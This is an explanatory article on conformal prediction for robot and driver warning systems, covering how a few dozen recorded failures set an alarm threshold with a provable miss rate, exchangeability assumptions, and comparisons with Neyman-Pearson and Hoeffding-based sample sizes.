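# Conformal warning systems that bound how often robot failures go unflagged

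## What a robot warning system does and when it errs

A robot warning system is software that monitors a robot at work and raises an alarm when a failure seems imminent, so that a person or a backup controller can step in. Engineers have built such monitors for decades by duplicating hardware, analysing signals or checking whether readings are physically plausible. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that these methods typically come without performance guarantees. Such guarantees matter more now that robots rely on learned components, because nobody can work out from first principles when a neural network will misjudge a scene. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique from the 1990s, uses a few dozen recorded failures to decide when the alarm should go off, and guarantees that on average at most a chosen share of future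 failures will pass without an alarm.

### A driver alert

Luo and colleagues use the running example of a car that should warn its driver when another vehicle is about to come too close. A forecasting model takes the current positions of nearby cars and predicts where they will be over the next few seconds. This forecast is Y, and the true future, meaning what will happen if nobody reacts to a warning, is Z. The system must use Y to decide whether to warn, without access to Z.

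The *safety score*, f(Z), is a number computed from what actually happened. Here it could be the distance to the nearest car. A failure is any case where f(Z) is below a fixed limit, f₀. The *surrogate score*, g(Y), is a number available before the outcome is known, with lower values meaning less safe. In this example, it is the forecast distance to the nearest car. The alarm goes off when g(Y) falls below an alarm threshold.

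The limit is the distance that someone has decided is too close. Calibration sets the alarm threshold, which is the forecast distance below which the alarm goes off. If forecasts were perfect, the two would be equal. But suppose the limit is 5 metres and the forecast puts the nearest car at 8 metres, then its driver swerves and the real gap shrinks to 4 metres. An alarm threshold of 5 metres would miss this failure, while one of 9 metres would catch it but also go off for many cars that were never going to come closer than 8 metres.

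Plain distance is a crude score, and in their experiments Luo and colleagues use a weighted distance that counts a car along the direction of travel as closer than a car equally far to the side. For a robot arm picking up objects, their surrogate score is a neural network's predicted probability that the grasp will succeed, and the true outcome is whether the arm picked up the object. When nobody can write down a safety score, a person can judge safety instead. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) replace f and f₀ with the judgement of a person who watches the robot's runs and stops any that turn unsafe. Their surrogate score is the distance from the robot's current state to the most similar state at which the observer stopped an earlier run.

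The bound on missed failures holds for almost any surrogate score g, but a poor score causes needless alarms.

### Misses and false alarms

Each case ends in one of four ways. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 driving situations of which 40 turn out unsafe.

| | Failure: f(Z) below f₀ | No failure: f(Z) at or above f₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | caught failure: 38 | false alarm: 96 |
| No alarm | miss: 2 | correct silence: 864 |
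| Total | 40 | 960 |
| Error rate | miss rate: 2/40 = 5% | false-alarm rate: 96/960 = 10% |

Both error rates are conditional probabilities:

- miss rate = Pr[no alarm | f(Z) < f₀]
- false-alarm rate = Pr[alarm | f(Z) ≥ f₀]

Statisticians also call the miss rate the false-negative rate and the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate. The condition after the bar fixes the denominator, and most misreadings come from using a different one. In the table, 2 of the 1,000 situations are unflagged failures, or 0.2%, but the miss rate is 5% because its denominator is the 40 failures. Of the 134 alarms, 38 preceded a failure, so 28% were genuine, not the 90% that a false-alarm rate of 10% might suggest.

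A low miss rate is easy to get. A system that always sounds its alarm has a miss rate of zero, but its false-alarm rate is 100%, so no driver would leave it on. An alarm that goes off at random 95% of the time has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 95%. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on the grasping task by replacing the surrogate score with random noise. The miss rate stayed within its bound, but the false-alarm rate was between 90% and 95%. Any guarantee about misses therefore has to be judged together with the false-alarm rate. Luo and colleagues aim for a provably small miss rate, such as 2%, with as few false alarms as the surrogate score allows.

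### Why thirty out of thirty proves little

Teams usually tune a detector by trying different thresholds on past data until it misses few failures. If a fixed alarm catches all 30 of a team's recorded failures, its observed miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate could still be 5% or higher.

An alarm that catches all 30 failures in a test may still miss others. If the true miss rate is p and the failures are independent, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − p)³⁰, which is about 21% when p = 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact upper limit on the event rate when no events are seen, a problem medical researchers meet when a small trial shows no side effects. After n cases without an event, the highest event rate compatible with the data at confidence 1 − α is 1 − α^(1/n). For 30 failures with no misses,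 the limit at 95% confidence is about 9.5%. To bring it below 5%, the alarm must catch 59 failures out of 59. Carter and Woolson also repeat an older warning from diagnostic testing that seeing zero false negatives in a small sample leads to unreasonable optimism.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes the team set the alarm's threshold before looking at the 30 failures. If they raised the threshold until the alarm caught all 30, the perfect record was guaranteed and is not an independent test.

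Luo and colleagues ask whether 30 examples of danger are enough to tune a useful warning system with a provable miss rate of 5%, and they answer yes. They prove a bound on the chance of missing the next failure, averaged over the sets of failures that might have been recorded. The proof assumes that the recorded failures and the next one were equally likely to occur in any order.

### Exchangeability and equal ranks

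Cases are *exchangeable* if every order in which they could have come is equally probable, meaning that their joint probability distribution stays the same under any permutation. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) illustrates this with two people, Joe and Bill. Joe writes each value in a series on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands the bag to Bill. If the values are exchangeable, Bill can look at every tile and still do no better than chance at reconstructing the original order.

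Conformal prediction needs one consequence of this. Take N recorded scores and one new score, all exchangeable, with no two equal. The new score is then equally likely to be the smallest of the N + 1, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, with probability 1/(N + 1) for each rank. The proof is a matter of counting. There are (N + 1)! possible orders, all equally probable, and N! of them put the new score in any given place. Feldman and colleagues write the same fact as

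Pr(s₍new₎ ≤ s₍k₎) = k/(N + 1),

where s₍k₎ is the k-th smallest of the recorded scores.

With surrogate scores from 30 recorded failures, this means that the next failure has a 1 in 31 chance, about 3.2%, of getting a safer score from the forecaster than every recorded failure. Calibration uses such probabilities to set an alarm threshold. The 3.2% is an average over all the sets of 30 failures that the team might have collected, while Carter and Woolson's 9.5% limit above applies to one fixed alarm at 95% confidence, so the two figures don't conflict.

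The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or on whether the forecasts are any good. Ties are a minor problem because equal scores share a rank. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, breaks them by adding a little random noise to every score, which makes all ranks equally likely again. A more practical danger is training the forecasting model on the same cases that later set the threshold. Its forecasts may be better for those cases than for new ones, and then a new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. Luo and colleagues therefore calibrate on data that their forecaster, the off-the-shelf model Trajectron++, had not trained on.

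### One drive or many

Independent cases from a single distribution are always exchangeable. Exchangeable cases are identically distributed but not necessarily independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

Suppose an engineer cuts driving logs into snippets a few seconds long and takes 30 of them, each from a different, randomly chosen drive. These snippets are independent, so an overestimated gap in one gives no information about the error in another. Now suppose she takes all 30, in random order, from one rainy drive, and the rain adds two metres to every forecast gap. The snippets are now dependent, because one inflated score makes it likely that the next is inflated too. But every order of the 30 is equally probable, so they are still exchangeable among themselves. Kuchibhotla proves more generally that scores are exchangeable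 if each is the sum of its own independent part, drawn from one distribution, and a random part common to all. The common part makes them dependent.

A warning system needs the recorded cases and the new one to be exchangeable, so the source of the recordings matters. Thirty snippets, each from a different random drive, and one snippet from a thirty-first drive meet this condition. Any other snippet from the thirty-first drive would also meet it, as long as the snippets are considered one at a time. Luo and colleagues rely on this because a car in service produces long strings of correlated moments, which violate the assumptions of methods that require independence. Misses may therefore cluster within a drive, even though each failure, considered individually, has only a small chance of going unflagged.

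Thirty snippets from the rainy drive plus one from another day are not exchangeable. The 30 share an error that the new one lacks, so swapping the new one with any of them would change the joint distribution. This is true even if both drives were drawn at random from the same pool, so that every score taken alone has the same distribution. Luo and colleagues therefore draw one trajectory at random from each scene in public driving data such as nuScenes (952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore). They still rely on their own judgement that different scenes are distinct enough to count as exchangeable. They call exchangeability a strong assumption, and it fails if the roads or the robot change after the recording.

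### Where the idea came from

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, trace conformal prediction to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999. Vovk had studied random sequences as a student of Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, and the idea of scoring how badly a case fits with the others grew out of that subject. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) presented a forerunner of the method, which modified a standard classifier to give a measure of the evidence for each prediction. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he, Vovk and Gammerman were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005).

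In its original form, the method outputs a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 95%. That probability is an average over all cases, so the error rate for one kind of case can be much higher. Shafer and Vovk show this on handwritten digits from US mail. A predictor with 5% error overall was wrong on more than 11% of the fives, which are easy to mistake for other digits. Calibrating each digit against earlier examples of the same digit brought the error on fives close to 5%, but the predictor then gave several candidate digits more often. Calibrating separately for each class is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, points out that it lets the user control the counterparts of the false-positive and false-negative rates.

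A warning system needs the separate calibration. In the table above, only 4% of situations are unsafe, so a system that never raises an alarm is right 96% of the time and would satisfy a 95% guarantee over all cases. Luo and colleagues therefore calibrate on unsafe situations alone, and their alarm goes off whenever the label set includes "unsafe". They released the work as a preprint in 2021, presented it at the 2022 Workshop on the Algorithmic Foundations of Robotics, and published an extended article in 2023 that added proofs and further experiments, including the one with random noise. According to Feldman and colleagues, roboticists who used conformal prediction to detect anomalies had been calibrating the rate of false alarms. Luo and colleagues calibrated the miss rate instead, which requires recordings of failures, and these are scarce when a robot works well.

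## Setting the alarm threshold from recorded failures

A new failure's score is equally likely to take any rank among the recorded failures' scores, so an engineer can set the miss rate by choosing how many of the top ranks get no alarm. With 30 recorded failures, an alarm that sounds unless the new score is higher than all of theirs misses one failure in 31 on average. Luo and colleagues use this idea in Algorithm 1, which determines whether to issue a warning for each new forecast.

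### Algorithm 1

The procedure needs a set of recorded cases, each with its forecast Y and its true outcome Z. It also needs the two scores f and g, the limit f₀, and a number ε that controls how many of the top ranks go without an alarm. For each new forecast Ŷ, the steps are:

1. Keep only the recorded cases that ended in failure, meaning f(Z) < f₀, and compute the surrogate score g(Y) of each. Call their number M.
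2. Count the recorded failures whose score is lower than g(Ŷ). Call this number N.
3. If some recorded failures have exactly the same score as the new case, draw a whole number U at random between 0 and the number of these ties. Without ties, U is 0.
4. Compute q = (N + U + 1)/(M + 1).
5. Raise the alarm if q ≤ 1 − ε. Otherwise stay silent.

The sum N + U + 1 is the new score's rank among all M + 1 scores, counted from the least safe, and q is that rank divided by M + 1. The alarm therefore goes off unless q is greater than 1 − ε.

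In an invented example of the driver alert, a team has recorded 30 failures and sets ε to 0.018. The forecaster predicts a gap of 8 metres to the nearest car, and 24 of the 30 recorded failures had a smaller forecast gap. Then q = 25/31, or about 0.81. This is below 1 − ε = 0.982, so the driver gets a warning. The alarm stays silent only if the forecast gap is larger than all 30 recorded ones, which makes q = 31/31.

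Step 3 rarely matters for distances measured to the centimetre, but it does for coarse scores. If the new case ties with two recorded failures, it could rank below both, between them or above both, and U randomly determines which. The drawback is that two identical situations can get different decisions.

The procedure ranks every new situation among the past failures, whether or not the situation will turn out to be one. Angelopoulos and colleagues write this kind of comparison as a p-value. In the terms of a warning system, it is

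p = (1 + number of recorded failures scoring at least as high as the new case)/(1 + M).

The system tests the hypothesis that the new case is a failure like the recorded ones. A small p is evidence against this hypothesis because few failures score as high as the new case, so the alarm stays silent only when p is small enough.

### From equal ranks to a bound

Suppose the new case does end in failure. Its rank, N + U + 1, is then equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to M + 1, because the M + 1 failures are exchangeable and step 3 puts tied scores in random order. Algorithm 1 misses the failure when the rank is above (1 − ε)(M + 1). The number of such ranks is

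M + 1 − ⌊(1 − ε)(M + 1)⌋ = ⌈ε(M + 1)⌉,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number and ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. Each rank has probability 1/(M + 1), so

Pr[miss] = ⌈ε(M + 1)⌉/(M + 1) < ε + 1/(M + 1),

because rounding up adds less than 1. The right-hand side is the bound in Proposition 1 of Luo and colleagues, who call the extra 1/(M + 1) the discretization error. It exists because M failures divide the scale into only M + 1 steps, and the alarm can't stay silent for a fraction of a step.

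A team that wants a miss rate of at most ε* should therefore run Algorithm 1 with ε = ε* − 1/(M + 1), the largest value for which the proof guarantees this bound. A larger ε means fewer alarms, so this choice keeps false alarms as low as the proof allows.

### Why safe cases play no part

Step 1 discards every safe case, and safe cases make up most of the data in most recordings. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the proof needs exchangeability among the failures alone, whereas all the cases, safe and unsafe, are assumed to be exchangeable together with the new one.

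A short lemma in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues fills the gap by showing that, given which positions in the sequence of cases hold failures, every order of the failures is equally probable. Because the whole sequence is exchangeable, shuffling the failures among those positions while leaving the safe cases in place doesn't change the joint distribution. It also doesn't change which positions hold failures. The argument works for any set of positions, so the bound holds for any number of failures in the recording.

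Calibrating on the rare class alone is also useful outside robotics. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) does this for passport-style photographs. Most of these photographs comply with the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the method calibrates separately on those that violate them.

A team still needs safe cases to measure the false-alarm rate. But the proportion of safe cases can differ between the recordings and later use without affecting the bound on misses, as long as the failures in both come from the same source.

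### Why a poor forecaster does not break the bound

The proof needs only that the same function g, fixed in advance, gives a score to every failure, old and new.

If a forecaster puts every car 10 metres too far away, the scores of the recorded failures rise by 10 metres and so does the threshold, so the alarm goes off in the same situations as before. The same is true of any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. A team can therefore use a neural network's confidence as its surrogate score without checking whether a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance.

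A useless forecaster might always predict a gap of 8 metres. Every score then ties, so only the random draw in step 3 decides whether the alarm goes off. With 30 recorded failures and a 5% target, it goes off with probability 30/31 in any situation, safe or not. The miss rate is 3.2%, which is within the target, but the false-alarm rate is 96.8%. The test with random noise on the grasping task showed the same pattern.

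A team can't use the same 30 failures to choose among ten surrogate scores and then calibrate the chosen one, for the same reason that it can't train the forecaster on them. It has to either choose the score beforehand using other data or use fresh failures for the calibration.

### A 5% target in numbers

A simpler rule does without random numbers and sets one threshold in advance. Sort the M failure scores from lowest to highest and raise the alarm whenever the new score is at or below the k-th smallest, with

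k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − ε*)⌉.

Statisticians call the k-th smallest value in a sample its k-th order statistic. By the equal-ranks fact, the chance that a new failure scores above this value is 1 − k/(M + 1), which is at most ε*. Ties can only add alarms, so the bound still holds. If k is larger than M, no recorded score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the alarm has to go off every time.

The plain rule differs from Algorithm 1 only in its rounding. It rounds up the number of ranks that trigger an alarm, while Algorithm 1 rounds down and uses a smaller ε to stay within the target. When there are no ties, the two give the same threshold except where ε*(M + 1) is a whole number, in which case Algorithm 1 is one rank more conservative than necessary. For a 5% target, this happens at 19, 39 and 59 recorded failures.

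| Recorded failures | Plain rule: threshold | Miss rate | Algorithm 1, recommended ε: threshold | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | none, always alarms | 0 | none, always alarms | 0 |
| 19 | highest failure score | 1/20 = 5.0% | none, always alarms | 0 |
| 20 | highest | 1/21 = 4.8% | highest | 1/21 = 4.8% |
| 30 | highest | 1/31 = 3.2% | highest | 1/31 = 3.2% |
| 39 | second highest | 2/40 = 5.0% | highest | 1/40 = 2.5% |
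| 40 | second highest | 2/41 = 4.9% | second highest | 2/41 = 4.9% |
| 59 | third highest | 3/60 = 5.0% | second highest | 2/60 = 3.3% |

At 19 failures the recommended ε is 0.05 − 1/20 = 0, and Algorithm 1 with ε = 0 never stays silent. One more failure makes it useful. In general the smallest workable number is about 1/ε*, which means 20 failures for a 5% target and 100 for a 1% target. Luo and colleagues advise going a little beyond the minimum, to about 1.5/ε* − 1, and this is where their figure of about 30 failures for 5% comes from. (Their article has "false positive rate" at this point, where the context requires the false-negative rate.)

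The miss rates in the table rise and fall, so recording more failures does not steadily make the alarm safer. Between 20 and 38 failures, the threshold stays at the highest failure score and the miss rate falls from 4.8% to 2.6%. At 39 failures, the rule can ignore the highest score, and the miss rate rises back to the target. Further recordings lower the threshold, which reduces false alarms.

That gain can be large when the forecaster was badly wrong about a single case. Suppose the three highest forecast gaps among 39 recorded failures are 7.4, 8.2 and 11.6 metres. The plain rule sets its threshold at 8.2 metres, and Algorithm 1 with the recommended ε sets it at 11.6. If the forecaster puts a car at 8.5 metres, Algorithm 1 warns and the plain rule does not. Algorithm 1 would also warn about every harmless car forecast between 8.2 and 11.6 metres. Both rules meet the 5% target, and with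 exactly 39 failures there is no good reason to prefer the higher threshold.

### The driver-alert experiment

Luo and colleagues tried Algorithm 1 on recorded driving. Their forecasts came from Trajectron++, a neural network published in 2020 that represents the road users in a scene as a graph and predicts a range of possible paths for each. They used the same function for both scores, applying it to the true paths to get the safety score and to the forecast paths to get the surrogate score.

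This function is the weighted distance mentioned earlier. It scales the gap along the car's direction of travel by the car's speed and the sideways gap by about half a car's width. This makes the score resemble time to collision, a common measure in road safety. Luo and colleagues did not use time to collision itself because it is infinite unless two vehicles are on an exact collision course, so it jumps when one of them turns slightly.

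They used two public datasets and drew one trajectory at random from each scene:

| | nuScenes | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 952 | about 16,000 |
| Length of a scene | 20 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Share of scenes for calibration | 105 scenes | 15% |
| Unsafe cases for calibration | 50 to 70 | about 50 |

They repeated each experiment 100 times and averaged the results. Each time, they pooled the available cases, shuffled them, and split them again into calibration and test sets of the original sizes. On nuScenes they varied the limit f₀ and the target, and on Lyft only the target.

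The average miss rate stayed within the bound of Proposition 1 in every setting, came within one or two percentage points of the chosen ε, and varied little between splits. The false-alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%. This is a very good result for a system calibrated on a few dozen failures, and it shows that a warning system can have a provable bound on its miss rate without constantly raising alarms.

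The mix of safe and unsafe cases makes the nuScenes results somewhat less impressive. If each of the 105 nuScenes calibration scenes contributed one case, roughly half to two-thirds of the cases counted as unsafe, so "unsafe" must have included a lot of ordinary traffic that was nowhere near a collision. A test set of 150 scenes with the same mix would contain only 50 to 80 safe cases, so a false-alarm rate below 1% means less than one false alarm per split. On Lyft, about 50 unsafe cases in some 2,400 calibration scenes would be about 2%, which is closer to what a driver would call danger. Luo and colleagues describe the Lyft results as qualitatively similar.

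### What a shuffled test can show

Shuffling makes the cases exchangeable because every way of dividing a fixed pool into calibration and test cases is equally likely. The theorem therefore applies to the average miss rate whatever the pool contains. Boston and Singapore have different roads, and traffic drives on opposite sides, but a random split puts scenes from both cities into both sets. A miss rate clearly above the bound would have suggested a programming error.

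The experiment therefore checks that the method's proven guarantee holds when its assumption is true. It does not test whether the assumption is true on the road, where the driving happens after the recordings are made, perhaps in different weather or another town. Testing that would require calibrating on one city or month and measuring misses on another, without shuffling the data.

No theorem fixes the false-alarm rate, so it had to be measured. On these datasets, Trajectron++ separated unsafe from safe cases well enough for a useful alarm. The exact figures are now dated, because forecasting has improved since. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026) reports that Trajectron++ misplaced vehicles on nuScenes by 0.90 metres on average, and that combining its forecasts with paths from Kalman filters, a standard tracking technique,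 cut the error to 0.78 metres. *SIPTraj* (2026), a forecaster that works without maps, reduced the average error of the best of its five predicted paths by 22% compared with an earlier method of the same kind. Trajectron++ is still used as a baseline, for instance in *A Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (2026).

A better forecaster wouldn't change the bound on misses but would probably reduce false alarms. Luo and colleagues expected this reduction from models trained on industrial amounts of data. It isn't guaranteed, because the false-alarm rate depends on how well the forecasts separate the worst-predicted failures from safe traffic, and a forecaster can have a lower average error without separating them better.

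### The same rule for fire alarms

More recently, *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested the plain rule on cameras that watch for fire, using two small image-recognition networks that anyone can download. The networks draw boxes around suspected flames or smoke and assign each box a confidence. The simplest score for an image is the highest confidence of any box. Here a high score means danger, so the rule is reversed, and the threshold goes near the bottom of the sorted scores from images that do show fire or smoke.

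Users commonly pick a fixed threshold such as 0.5. At that threshold, one of two networks missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%, which could not have been known without labelled images. For a target miss rate of 5%, calibration typically set their thresholds at 0.28 and 0.42. Sandireddy repeated the calibration on 200 random halves of a test set of 4,306 images, using three ways of scoring an image. The average miss rate was 4.8% or 4.9% for every combination of network and scoring method, and the false-alarm rate was between 1.2% and 3.0%.

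For a 1% target, the false-alarm rate rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%. The network had drawn no box in some of the missed images, such as those with a tiny fire on the horizon or a faint plume in haze, so they scored zero and no threshold above zero could catch them. When the share of such images is close to the limit set by the target, the threshold has to fall almost to zero, and more harmless scenes set off the alarm. The calibrated alarm also caught only about 92% of the images that showed smoke without flames, and met its overall target because it caught nearly all the images that showed both. These tests, too, used random halves of one dataset, so they don't show how the alarm would perform with a new camera or in a different season.

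### Monitors calibrated on successes

Many robot monitors apply the same arithmetic to successful runs instead of failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates on 19 successful runs of a surgical robot, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Its score rises as the robot's behavior becomes more unusual, and the threshold is the highest score in any of the 19 runs. This is the row for 19 cases in the table above, except that 1/20 is now the chance that a new successful run sets off the alarm. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also calibrates a monitor for a two-armed robot on normal runs only, to bound its false-alarm rate.

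A new robot may have only successful runs to calibrate on, but a monitor calibrated on them has no bound on how often it misses failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) says that its own monitor's calibration can't guarantee that failures are detected, and that no method could do so without either failure data or assumptions about what unfamiliar situations look like. The monitor did detect failures well in experiments, but this is evidence only about the failures in those experiments.

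### Neyman–Pearson classification

Neyman–Pearson classification, named after a classical theory of hypothesis testing, is closely related to the conformal alarm. It covers problems where one kind of error is much worse than the other, such as telling a cancer patient that she is healthy. It aims to keep the probability of the worse error below a chosen limit while making the other as small as possible. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives an "umbrella algorithm" for doing this with any classifier that produces a score.

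They first tested ordinary tuning on 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 points each. In each dataset, they chose the threshold at which the observed rate of the worse error was just within 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which tests the threshold on held-out parts of the data in turn, did no better.

The umbrella algorithm also takes its threshold from the ordered scores of held-out cases. In the terms of a warning system, these are M recorded failures, and the alarm goes off when the new score is at or below the k-th smallest. The difference is in how it chooses k. Imagine the score that exactly 5% of all possible failures exceed. If the threshold lies below that score, the true miss rate is above 5%. This happens when at least k of the M recorded failures fall below it, which has probability

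v(k) = Σ C(M, j) · 0.95^j · 0.05^(M − j), summed over j from k to M,

where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of M. The algorithm takes the smallest k for which v(k) is at most a tolerance δ, for example 5%.

Even the highest failure score, k = M, satisfies this only if 0.95^M ≤ 0.05, which requires 59 failures. This is the same 59 as in the calculation for a fixed alarm that catches every failure in a test. With a tolerance of 10% the minimum is 45 failures, and for a miss rate of 10% with a tolerance of 5% it is 29. (Tong and colleagues print these last two numbers the wrong way round.)

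The umbrella algorithm needs more recorded failures than the conformal rule because it gives a stronger guarantee. The conformal rule's guarantee is marginal, meaning the miss rate is at most 5% on average over all the sets of failures a team might have recorded. The umbrella algorithm's guarantee is calibration-conditional, meaning that, with 95% confidence, the threshold a team gets from its own recorded failures has a true miss rate of at most 5%. The umbrella algorithm also needs a stronger assumption, that the failures are independent draws from one distribution. Tong and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation.

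One of Tong and colleagues' examples is the Early Warning Project, a warning system with few recorded failures that estimates the risk of mass atrocities around the world. A state-led mass killing began in the following year in only 60 of its 6,365 usable observations. With the best of three classifiers, they found that a 20% limit on missed killings, at 90% confidence, was reasonable if analysts could accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. The method is still in use, and the software package *HNPclassifier* (2026) extends it to several classes ranked by severity.

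For a team with 59 recorded failures and a 5% target, the plain conformal rule sets the threshold at the third-highest failure score. The umbrella algorithm with a 5% tolerance has to use the highest score, and can't use the second highest until the team has recorded 93 failures.

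## What the guarantee promises and how many failures it needs

The marginal guarantee of the plain conformal rule and the calibration-conditional guarantee of the umbrella algorithm both apply to all failures taken together, so the miss rate can be higher in some conditions than in others. A driver who hears that an alarm misses at most 5% of dangerous situations probably expects that limit to hold in the rain as well as in sunshine.

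### Three guarantees

Let D be the set of recorded failures and V(D) the true miss rate of the alarm calibrated on it, meaning the share of all future failures from the same source that this alarm would miss. For a 5% target, the guarantees are:

- marginal: the average of V(D) over all possible sets D is at most 5%;
- calibration-conditional: V(D) is at most 5% for at least 95% of all possible sets D (or whatever confidence the team chooses);
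- for each kind of situation: the miss rate is at most 5% among failures in the rain, at most 5% among failures in sunshine, and so on for any other condition that matters.

Machine-learning researchers often call a calibration-conditional guarantee a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, likewise separate existing methods that bound an average, such as conformal prediction, from those that give a bound with high probability, such as Learn then Test.

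The marginal guarantee can hold while the guarantee for each kind of situation fails. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 failures happen in the rain, and rain makes the forecaster overestimate gaps. An alarm might miss 50 of the 200 failures in the rain and none of the 800 in sunshine. Its miss rate is 5% overall and 25% in the rain. Recording more failures from the same mix of weather wouldn't help, because the threshold would settle at the score that 5% of all failures exceed, and those failures would still be ones that happened in the rain.

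Vovk found a milder case of this in a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, its error rate averaged 6.7% on messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% on the others.

### How far one calibration can be off

The simplest threshold is the highest of N recorded failure scores. If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the reasoning behind the umbrella algorithm works for any miss rate p. The alarm's true miss rate is above p exactly when all N recorded scores lie below the score that a share p of all failures exceed. Each of them does so with probability 1 − p, so

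Pr[V(D) > p] = (1 − p)^N.

Integrating this over p from 0 to 1 gives an average miss rate of 1/(N + 1), matching the equal-ranks argument. With 19 recorded failures, the average is 5%, but about 13.5% of calibrations (0.9¹⁹) produce an alarm that misses more than 10% of failures. The true miss rate is above 5% in 38% of calibrations and below 3.6% in half of them.

Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, gives the law for lower thresholds too. If r of the N recorded failures score above the threshold, the true miss rate follows a beta distribution. The chance that it exceeds p is the sum v(k) from the umbrella algorithm, with k = N − r and with p in place of 5%. The plain rule with a 5% target has an average miss rate of exactly 5% at each of the following sizes:

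| Recorded failures | Failures above the threshold | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 38% | 13.5% |
| 59 | 2 | 43% | 5.7% |
| 99 | 4 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 199 | 9 | 46% | 0.4% |

Recording more failures doesn't make the alarm more likely to meet its target, because the rule lowers the threshold to keep the average at 5%. But having more recorded failures does make large overshoots rare.

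The 30 failures that Luo and colleagues recommend give an average miss rate of 3.2% and are a little safer than 19. There is still a 21% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. With 95% confidence it is at most 9.5%, the same limit that Carter and Woolson's formula gives for a fixed alarm with a perfect record. Here the team raised the threshold to get a perfect record, so the record itself is no evidence. The limit still holds if the threshold is the only thing that the team tuned on those failures, because it comes from the ranks of independent scores and doesn't depend on the record.

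Statisticians knew this law long before conformal prediction. Vovk traces it to the theory of tolerance limits, which are calculated from a sample to contain a stated share of a population. In 1941 Samuel Wilks published on the sample sizes they require, and in 1945 Henry Scheffé and John Tukey extended the theory. Control engineers know the law from scenario optimization, a method that chooses a design to satisfy a sample of random scenarios, sometimes after discarding a few of the worst. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that picking a conformal threshold is a one-dimensional problem of this kind, in which the failures above the threshold are the discarded scenarios.

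The law holds only if the team fixed the score before calibrating. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that earlier work had no comparable finite-sample result for methods that don't hold out calibration data. The nearest-neighbour alarm of Feldman and colleagues uses the same recorded failures for the score and the threshold, and has only a marginal guarantee.

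### 19, 59 or 599 failures

Luo and colleagues say that conformal calibration needs a number of failures proportional to 1/ε, whereas standard learning theory requires a number proportional to 1/ε². For a 5% target (ε = 0.05), that would mean about 20 failures instead of several hundred.

Their figure for learning theory comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed average can be from the true one. If a fixed alarm is tested on M failures, then with confidence 1 − δ its true miss rate is at most

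observed miss rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)).

Even if the alarm missed no failures in the test, this is below ε only when M is at least ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). With ε and δ both at 5%, that is about 599 failures.

But the exact calculation, which the umbrella algorithm uses, needs only 59 failures, because 0.95^59 is about 0.049. Vovk's paper gives both a simple version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which he calls somewhat crude, and an exact version based on the binomial distribution.

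| Target miss rate | Marginal guarantee | Calibration-conditional, exact, 95% confidence | Calibration-conditional, Hoeffding, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | about 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | about 599 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 | about 3,700 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | about 15,000 |

The stronger guarantee requires about three times as many failures at every target. In general it requires roughly ln(1/δ)/ε failures, which is also proportional to 1/ε. The loose inequality accounts for the rest of the gap, a factor of ten at the 5% target and fifty at the 1% target.

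Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it allows the same margin for every miss rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. An alarm with a true miss rate of 5% would have about a one in 22 trillion chance of catching 599 failures in a row, but the inequality only establishes that this chance is below about 5%. Luo and colleagues call their bound the tightest possible up to constants. That is right for miss rates near one half, but not for the much lower rates that a warning system with a small target has to meet.

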